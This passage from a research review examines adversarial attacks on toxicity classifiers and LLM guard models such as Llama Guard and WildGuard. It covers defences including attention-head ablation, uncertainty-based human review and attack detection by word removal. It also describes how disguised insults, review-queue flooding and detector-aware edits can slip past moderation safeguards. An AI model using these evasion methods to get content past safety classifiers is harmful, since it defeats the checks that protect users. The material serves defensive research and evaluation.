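The preprint's measure of explainability is also questionable. It is the share of words whose LIME score exceeds the standard deviation of the scores in the sentence. According to the preprint, a high value means a few words drive the decision. But in one of its examples, four words have scores of 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05. The standard deviation is about 0.004, so all four scores exceed it and the measure reaches its maximum of 1, even though no word stands out.

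The same example may not be a successful evasion. The new label's probability is only 34%, which can be the highest only with three or more classes. The study's three-class dataset uses that label's number for hate speech. If the example uses the same numbering, the attack changed "offensive" to "hateful", which wouldn't get a post past a filter.

### Switching off attention heads

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the attention heads that contribute to errors in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Both models have 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and a head determines how much information each token takes from the others. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in the loss. A head helps to classify ordinary texts if the loss on them rises without it, and contributes to the errors on adversarial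 texts if the loss on those falls.

They trained both models on Jigsaw, a dataset of human-written comments, and on ToxiGen, then attacked the four resulting classifiers using their gradients. In one printed example, changing "the USA" to "the us" in a complaint about the immigration system caused a false alarm. The paper says that the attacks reduced accuracy to nearly zero, but this is true only of the altered texts that fooled the classifier, which were the ones kept for the next step. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy returned on those texts:

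| Classifier | Attack success rate | One head off | Five heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 67.9% | +50.5 | +84.9 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 32.6% | +70.4 | +76.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 69.1% | +23.6 | +34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 60.8% | +23.5 | +38.9 |

For each model, the most harmful head was the same on both datasets. Heads chosen on one half of the adversarial texts worked just as well on the other half, so the choice of heads wasn't due to chance.

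Switching off one head as a defence gained 70 points, but on Jigsaw it mostly removed false alarms. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments that the researchers attacked were toxic, so at least 88% of the texts that fooled BERT, and at least 76% of those that fooled RoBERTa, must be harmless comments that the attack had turned into false alarms. A program that labelled every comment "non-toxic" would get all of those right and score higher than either classifier with one head off.

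Furniturewala and Zubiaga also varied the share of toxic texts in the test, with two heads off. These are the changes in accuracy on Jigsaw, in percentage points:

| Share of toxic texts | BERT, adversarial | BERT, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | RoBERTa, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +66.5 | −0.9 | +87.1 | −1.7 |
| 50% | +36.4 | −9.6 | +48.6 | −19.5 |
| 90% | +7.3 | −18.6 | +9.9 | −36.9 |

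The gains fall in an almost straight line that reaches about zero at 100%, so switching off these heads recovers almost none of the toxic comments that the attack had hidden. By the same calculation, switching them off would make BERT miss about 21 more of every 100 ordinary toxic comments, and RoBERTa about 41 more. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the heads detect toxicity. The paper emphasises a loss of at most 0.6 points, but that figure comes from a test set in which 7.9% of comments are toxic, so labelling everything "non-toxic" already gives 92% accuracy.

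On ToxiGen, the method recovered some toxic texts. With 90% toxic texts, accuracy on the adversarial ones rose by 15.5 points for BERT and 38.4 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on ordinary texts changed by less than 2 points. But guessing would get half of these adversarial texts right. Adding adversarial texts to the training data worked better, with 45% and 59% accuracy on adversarial texts and no loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. The study doesn't include a new attack on the changed classifiers.

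The study also tests Meta's Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. Its accuracy on ToxiGen was only 69% before any attack. The paper reports that a gradient attack succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 texts, but the model would be expected to label only roughly 1,380 of them correctly without an attack. Unless the researchers had removed the model's existing errors beforehand, some of the reported successes were texts it already mislabeled. Texts made to fool BERT and RoBERTa on ToxiGen caused far fewer new errors in Llama Guard 2, at a rate of 8% to 15% overall but 31% to 42% for toxic texts.

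Switching off one attention head near the start of the network raised Llama Guard 2's accuracy on the adversarial texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. None of the ten heads most involved in the errors was among the ten most important for ordinary texts, so switching them off might reduce performance on ordinary texts less than it did on Jigsaw. The researchers didn't measure this, although the abstract's wording suggests that the reduction was small here too.

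### Differences between demographic groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the attacks on texts about 20 demographic groups in Jigsaw and 13 in ToxiGen, then switched off two heads. On Jigsaw, this restored an average of 67 points of accuracy for BERT and 57 for RoBERTa, but the gains varied widely between groups. BERT regained 50 points on comments about Black people, 58 on comments about white people and 90 on comments about Hindus. On ToxiGen, the average gains were 26 points for BERT and 27 for RoBERTa. The largest were 41 and 43 points, for texts about Native Americans. The smallest was 10 points, for texts about Chinese people, and gains were also low for texts about disabled people.

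The paper takes this as evidence that some groups are more vulnerable to attack, but the figures measure how much accuracy recovers when two heads are switched off, not how often the attack succeeded for each group. The differences on Jigsaw have a simpler explanation. If switching off the heads only removes false alarms, a group's gain will be smaller when more of the adversarial comments about it are toxic.

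The largest gains on Jigsaw, including the 90 points for Hindus and 100 for people with intellectual or learning disabilities, come from groups with fewer than 30 adversarial comments. On ToxiGen, groups average about 50 to 55 texts, so a typical group's figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. The groups at the two extremes probably differ, but the ranking of the groups between them is unreliable.

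The paper also reports that texts about disability did poorly on ToxiGen and well on Jigsaw. For Jigsaw, it cites the 100-point gain in the very small group and an accuracy of 50% to 55% for comments about mental illness. It describes both as above average, but the accuracy is below the averages of 67% and 57%.

### Altered text in recent tests

Disguised words were still a serious problem for the nine existing toxicity detectors that Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared in *ContiGuard*. They altered Jigsaw comments in nine ways, again without using any score to guide the changes. The detectors' accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 89% on ordinary comments to between 55% and 65% on average on the altered ones. Perspective reached 65% and OpenAI's moderation service 63%. Guessing would give 50% if the classes are balanced, as the many results close to 50% suggest.

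The nine detectors averaged 56% to 61% accuracy across the different spelling changes and 53% when abbreviations or slang replaced the original wording. Adding distracting or authoritative-sounding text did less harm, leaving accuracy at 69% to 75%. Appended words were among the more effective attacks on the older classifiers, so detectors may have become less vulnerable to this kind of attack, although the added texts differed.

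Training on disguised words solves much of the problem for disguises that the developer already knows. A BERT classifier trained on all nine kinds reached 85.9% accuracy, but one trained on a single kind often did no better than chance on the others. Kang and colleagues designed ContiGuard for disguises that appear one after another. It uses a language model to infer an altered text's probable meaning, which it passes to the classifier. It also keeps some old examples to limit forgetting. After training on all nine kinds in sequence, its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 78.3% for a BERT classifier that continued training on each new kind without these additions.

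Kang and colleagues say their alterations are more extreme than those people use online, so the detectors may do better in practice. The comparison also leaves out guard models such as Llama Guard. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) sets up a similar test of three toxicity classifiers on plain and disguised Korean texts. Perspective's results will soon matter less because the service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

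### Which errors are confident

These attacks mostly exploit toxicity classifiers' failure to recognise disguised words. The classifiers also miss implicit hate and raise false alarms on harmless mentions of minority groups. Researchers have documented the classifiers' confidence much better for errors on disguised words than for the other two kinds of error.

If Perspective's scores are read as probabilities, the 2% to 20% it gave misspelled insults in the 2017 test corresponds to 80% to 98% confidence in "not toxic". The 2018 attack left that confidence between 63% and 85%. These are confident errors, but they come from nine sentences and a single service.

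The evidence on implicit hate is indirect. When Ocampo and colleagues steered a language model against HateBERT, the classifier gave the correct label a probability below a third for about 90% of the implicitly hateful messages. The rest of the probability may have gone to "explicitly hateful" rather than "not hateful", so this doesn't show that HateBERT confidently took the messages for harmless. Hartmann and colleagues report how often Perspective missed hateful statements in ToxiGen, but not how low it scored them. In one of Kumbam and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a sentence that assigns household chores by gender as harmless after two word swaps, but with a probability of just 51%.

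Confident false alarms do occur when a harmless sentence contains an insult or a swear word. Perspective scored the negated insults at 65% to 84%. In tests by Gröndahl and colleagues, four harmless sentences such as "I love you" scored between 0.02 and 0.06, and adding a swear word raised the scores to between 0.68 and 0.85. The second result is an error only under some definitions, since Perspective's definition of toxicity includes rude comments that aren't hateful.

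Neither test involved mentions of minority groups. The ToxiGen results on such mentions show how often the classifiers raised false alarms, but not how confident they were.

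## Using uncertainty to catch attacks and to send posts to human reviewers

A misspelled insult that scores 0.10 is especially hard to catch if a platform uses the classifier's score to decide which posts people check. Platforms commonly set two thresholds. They allow posts that score below the lower one, remove posts that score above the upper one and send the rest to human reviewers.

Take a platform with a million posts a day and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, and suppose 2% of the posts fall between them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

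| Score | Posts | Decision | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 970,000 | allow | 8,800 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 20,000 | human review | 6,000 |
| Above 0.8 | 10,000 | remove | 1,000 |

If each reviewer can check 500 posts a day, the platform needs 40 reviewers. Reviewers who never make mistakes would correct 6,000 of the 15,800 errors and never see the other 9,800.

An adversary can exploit this rule in two ways. One is to flood the queue. Adding 20,000 posts that score near 0.5 raises the platform's traffic by 2% but doubles the queue. Reviewers who still check 20,000 posts, picked at random from the queue, reach only half of the ordinary posts in it and correct about 3,000 errors instead of 6,000. The added posts don't have to break any rules or fool the classifier. The platform can limit the damage by capping how many posts from one account enter the queue and by reviewing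 near-identical posts together.

The adversary's other option is to avoid the queue. If the adversary posts 20,000 disguised insults that each score 0.10, the platform publishes all of them. The queue stays the same length, so nothing alerts the reviewers, and hiring more of them wouldn't help. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 would send the insults to the queue, along with every harmless post that scores between 0.1 and 0.3.

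Some platforms don't let the classifier remove posts. The documentation of a Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse suggests warning users at a score of about 0.85, while they are still writing. The plugin can also flag published posts above a chosen score, so moderators check the posts with the highest scores rather than those the classifier is uncertain about.

### Which posts to review

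*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares sending reviewers the posts with the highest toxicity score, p, with sending them the posts with the highest uncertainty, p(1 − p). This uncertainty measure peaks at p = 0.5 and ranks posts in the same order as entropy. If the classifier is calibrated and the threshold is 0.5, a reviewer has a 3% chance of changing the label of a post that scores 0.97 and a 45% chance of changing the label of one that scores 0.55.

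They call the share of reviewed posts that the classifier had labelled wrongly the review efficiency (RE). If people review a share α of all posts and are always right, then

accuracy with review = accuracy without review + α · RE(α)

In the example above, RE is 6,000 / 20,000 = 0.30, so review raises accuracy by 0.02 × 30% = 0.60 percentage points, from 98.42% to 99.02%.

Kivlichan and colleagues tested BERT classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The test data were other comments from those pages and comments from about 50 news sites, and the share sent for review ranged from 0.1% to 20%. Choosing comments for review by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, the combined AUC of the classifier and reviewers by about 0.01, and their combined AUPR by about 0.05. On the Wikipedia data, changing how comments were chosen improved the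 AUC more than any change to the classifier did, including averaging ten classifiers.

When people reviewed a large share of posts, choosing them by toxicity was more efficient than choosing them by uncertainty. Kivlichan and colleagues think this is because false alarms are more common than misses, so reviewing enough of the posts labelled toxic finds more errors. Toxicity became more efficient at a lower review share on the news comments, where toxic posts are rarer. Even then, choosing by uncertainty gave the higher AUC.

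The study also measured how well uncertainty predicts the classifier's errors. For a single BERT classifier, the AUPR was 0.41 on Wikipedia comments and 0.36 on news comments. A random ranking would score about the error rate, which was 0.08 and 0.04 respectively, so uncertainty is a useful guide. But a perfect ranking would score 1, and some of the shortfall comes from confident errors. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a classifier can be confidently wrong about comments with certain surface cues, such as those that use reclaimed insults or argue against hate speech.

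Their reviewers were simulated and always right, which probably makes the benefit look too large. Real reviewers may disagree about the ambiguous posts in the queue. Without the assumption, the gain in accuracy is

α · (reviewers' accuracy on the reviewed posts − classifier's accuracy on them)

The classifier in the example is right on 70% of the posts in the queue. If reviewers are right on 85% of them, review corrects a net 3,000 errors, instead of the 6,000 it would correct if reviewers made no mistakes. Kivlichan and colleagues recommend testing with real moderators. If the platform removes posts only with a moderator's approval, they suggest sending moderators a mixture of high-scoring posts and posts the classifier is unsure about.

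### Finding confident errors

Platforms can also check some posts regardless of their score. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI chose texts for people to label when it trained its moderation classifier. It chose some at random, some with high scores and some with scores closest to 0.5. Only the random group can include a harmful text with a score near 0.

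A random check of published posts works well against a large campaign but often misses rare content. If a platform publishes the 20,000 disguised insults along with 970,000 other posts, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of the insults. Hateful threats appeared in only 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, and at that rate a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. User reports can catch some of the posts that the random check misses, but only after people have seen them.

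Sending uncertain posts to reviewers does not catch confident false alarms, which need a different remedy. Earlier versions of OpenAI's classifier labelled the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Under the three-way rule, the platform would remove such a post automatically, and a reviewer would probably see it only if the person who posted it appealed. Markov and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 69,000 synthetic examples that paired negative statements with either groups of people or objects. The examples trained the classifier not to treat a group's name or a negative word as hateful by itself. The average AUPR for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

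### Removing words to detect an attack

A program could also look for signs that someone has altered a text, and send suspicious texts to reviewers even if the classifier is confident about them. Attacks such as TextFooler change as few words as possible, so the wrong label often depends on one or two replacements. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, detect this by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and running the classifier again. If y* is the label of the complete text and z_y is the logit for class y, the measure for a word w is

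WDR(w) = z_y*(text without w) − max_{y ≠ y*} z_y(text without w)

WDR stands for word-level differential reaction. It is the lead that the original label still has over the runner-up once the word is gone, so a negative value means that the label has changed. In one of their examples, a film review called the film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. These are the lead's values for each version:

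| Removed word | Original review | Altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing any one word from the original review doesn't change its label, but removing either replacement from the altered review brings back the correct label. The program sorts the values for all the words in a text and passes them to a second classifier, the detector, which predicts whether the text is an attack.

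Mosca and colleagues trained one detector on 3,000 long film reviews, half of them altered by the synonym attack PWWS. Its F1 (out of 100) was 92.1 on new reviews altered by the same attack, 94.2 on reviews altered by TextFooler and 88.0 on reviews altered by BAE. It also worked on news articles and on other target classifiers without retraining. Across two such detectors, the method beat an older one, based on how common the replacement words are, in 23 of 28 tests. F1 was much lower on short film reviews, between 68 and 76, because a single word often decides the label of an unaltered short text too. The same problem could affect toxicity classifiers, since removing "walnut" from the unaltered comment "you absolute walnut" would probably change its label.

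Half of the texts in these tests were attacks, but the share on a platform would be far lower. At its normal setting, one version of the detector caught 95.2% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged 10.5% of the originals. If 1,000 of a million daily posts were attacks and the rates stayed the same, it would flag 952 attacks and about 105,000 ordinary posts. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged posts would be attacks, and the review queue would be more than five times as long as the 20,000-post queue in the earlier example. The detector also needs an extra run of the classifier for every word in every post.

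The method may miss attacks that don't depend on a few replaced words. It wasn't designed for misspellings. If a classifier already treats a misspelled insult as an unknown word, replacing it with the "unknown" marker changes nothing. Long strings of friendly words at the end of a comment could also be hard to detect, because each word contributes only a little to the label.

An adversary who knows about the detector could probably defeat it at least some of the time. Most word-replacement attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the new label depends on the last few edits. An attack could instead continue until removing any single word no longer restores the old label. This would require more edits and make the meaning harder to preserve, but how much harder is unknown. Mosca and colleagues expect their method to inspire attacks that rely less on a few words, and they leave tests against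 such attacks, and on hate speech, to future work. The F1 scores therefore measure only how well the detector recognises attacks that were not designed to evade it.

### How far to trust a guard model's confidence

A chatbot company could apply the three-way rule to a guard model's scores. But guard models tend to be overconfident, so with fixed thresholds the middle band may be nearly empty. In tests by Liu and colleagues, calibration also varied between datasets. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. When guard models screened chatbots' answers, the ECE also depended on which chatbot had written them. WildGuard's was 9.2% for answers from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala, although some of these groups were small.

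Two further tests suggest why. In the first, Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's answer with a blank space. Three versions of Llama Guard gave the blank an average probability of about 63% of being safe if the user's question was harmless, but only 16% to 29% if the question was harmful. The models were evidently classifying the question when they should have classified the answer. The second test showed that a single word could change the probability sharply. The first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe and the one-word prompt "unsafe" only 18.2%.

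Corrections after training helped only a little. Temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on one dataset and applied to the others, lowered the first Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3%. Contextual calibration divides each class's probability by the probability the model gives that class for an empty input, so it needs no labelled data. It lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

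Whether calibration matters for human review depends on how the company chooses what to review. If it uses fixed thresholds, changing the temperature moves posts into or out of the middle band. If it instead sends the most uncertain 2% to reviewers, temperature scaling makes no difference, because it doesn't change how the posts rank by uncertainty.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to give a calibrated probability that a chatbot's finished answer will be unsafe, while the chatbot is still writing it. The guard model uses the probabilities that the chatbot has assigned to possible next tokens so far. To produce a training example, the researchers stop the chatbot after a few tokens and have it complete the answer 16 times. A separate judge model labels each completion as safe or unsafe, and the guard model is trained to predict the unsafe share, which is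 0.25 if 4 of the 16 are unsafe.

The paper claims that ProbGuard reduces the average ECE by 71.9% compared with the best of 13 other methods, from about 13.1% to 3.7%. It also claims a 79.6% reduction in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and target probabilities. These results come from the first ten tokens of each answer, across three chatbots and three sets of prompts.

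Both measures compare ProbGuard with targets set by Huang and colleagues' own judge model, so the judge's mistakes are counted as correct. The judge agreed with the human-made labels of one dataset 94.3% of the time, which is good, but ProbGuard could still share its errors. The comparison also favours ProbGuard because it was trained on this kind of target, while ordinary guard models are trained to judge the text they are given, and ten tokens often contain little to judge. ProbGuard's low ECE is therefore good evidence that training on sampled completions works, but weaker evidence that its probabilities match what people would consider unsafe. The paper also reports that few existing attacks on chatbots' safeguards got past ProbGuard, but an attack designed specifically to fool ProbGuard could succeed more often.

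### Passing hard cases to a larger model

A larger guard model can take over some of the reviewing from people. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a small program called a router to decide which texts need a guard model with 8 billion parameters and which can stay with one that has 1 billion. The larger model helps only when it is right and the smaller one is wrong, which was true of 5.09% of the texts in one test set. An ideal router that sent exactly these texts to the larger model would reach an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the small model alone and 0.71 for the large one alone. It would beat the large model because it would keep the small model's answer wherever only that answer is right. No real router can do this perfectly, since that would require the correct labels.

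The simplest practical router sends a text to the larger model if the smaller one's entropy is above 0.5 bits, which means a score between about 0.11 and 0.89. SafeRoute instead trains a small network on the smaller model's internal state, using past cases in which the larger model corrected an error. Averaged over six test sets, its F1 for identifying such cases was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for entropy. Temperature scaling lowered the entropy router's F1 to 0.17, which shows how much the performance of a fixed cut-off depends on the temperature. Entropy beat SafeRoute on only one of the six sets, OpenAI's moderation data.

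Lee and colleagues explain that even a perfectly calibrated small model can't predict whether a larger one would do better. If a text is ambiguous, both models may be uncertain, and passing it to the larger one wastes computing time. Entropy also can't identify errors the small model makes with high confidence, whereas a router can be trained to detect some of them from the small model's internal state.

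Both points apply to human review, which helps only when a person would do better than the classifier. A platform could train a router on its moderators' past corrections, provided the training data includes randomly chosen posts as well as ones the classifier is undecided about. The router would still be weak against new disguises, since Lee and colleagues note that SafeRoute depends on how well its training data covers the cases it is used on. An F1 of 0.50 also means many missed cases or unnecessary referrals.

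### Whether to hide the scores

Platforms can make attacks harder by rounding scores, returning only labels or limiting the number of queries. The evidence that scores help attackers is strong. Rusert and colleagues' attack, for example, did far more damage when it used the target classifier's own score than when it used another classifier's.

Light rounding gives little protection. Removing "bland", "slow", "soup" and "service" one at a time from the earlier soup review gives scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, rounded to one decimal place, so an attacker can still see which two words matter most. Returning only the label would hide the ranking, because all four versions are "negative". However, a three-way rule reveals more than a two-way rule if authors can tell that a post is waiting for review. A warning before publication, as in the Discourse plugin, also lets authors test a wording without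 posting it.

Query limits mainly stop attacks that start from scratch with each text. A limit of 50 queries per account would stop most of TextFooler's searches unless the attacker used several accounts. It would also make a program such as XARELLO much harder to train, but would hardly affect one that was already trained.

Neither measure stops disguises that attackers can create without seeing the classifier's scores, such as the misspellings and added words that Gröndahl and colleagues tested. Hiding scores can also make a weak classifier look robust.

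Outside researchers would lose a great deal without access to scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 research papers that used or criticised Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for toxicity detection, 50 to study online discussions, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training data, while the other 18 were critiques. Researchers can also use scores to find problems that labels alone don't show, such as a threshold that is too high.

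Perspective is still running, but it stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February 2026 and will shut down at the end of the year. Its notice attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and to changes in AI, not to attacks, and says Google's Jigsaw unit won't directly help users move to another service. Researchers will then be unable to repeat earlier measurements with the same tool.

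People who appeal a removal have a weaker claim to the exact score. They can learn from a score of 0.81 rather than 0.99 that the decision was close, but not which rule they broke or whether a person read the post. Knowing those two things would help them more, and would be less useful to an attacker than a number that changes with every edit. The reviewer who handles the appeal should see the score, but preferably after reading the post, so that a confident error by the classifier doesn't influence the decision.

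The best compromise is probably to show the public only labels and reasons, and to give approved researchers full scores and generous query limits while logging their queries. Some attackers might still gain access through a researcher's account, but people outside the company need the scores to check how often the classifier is confidently wrong.
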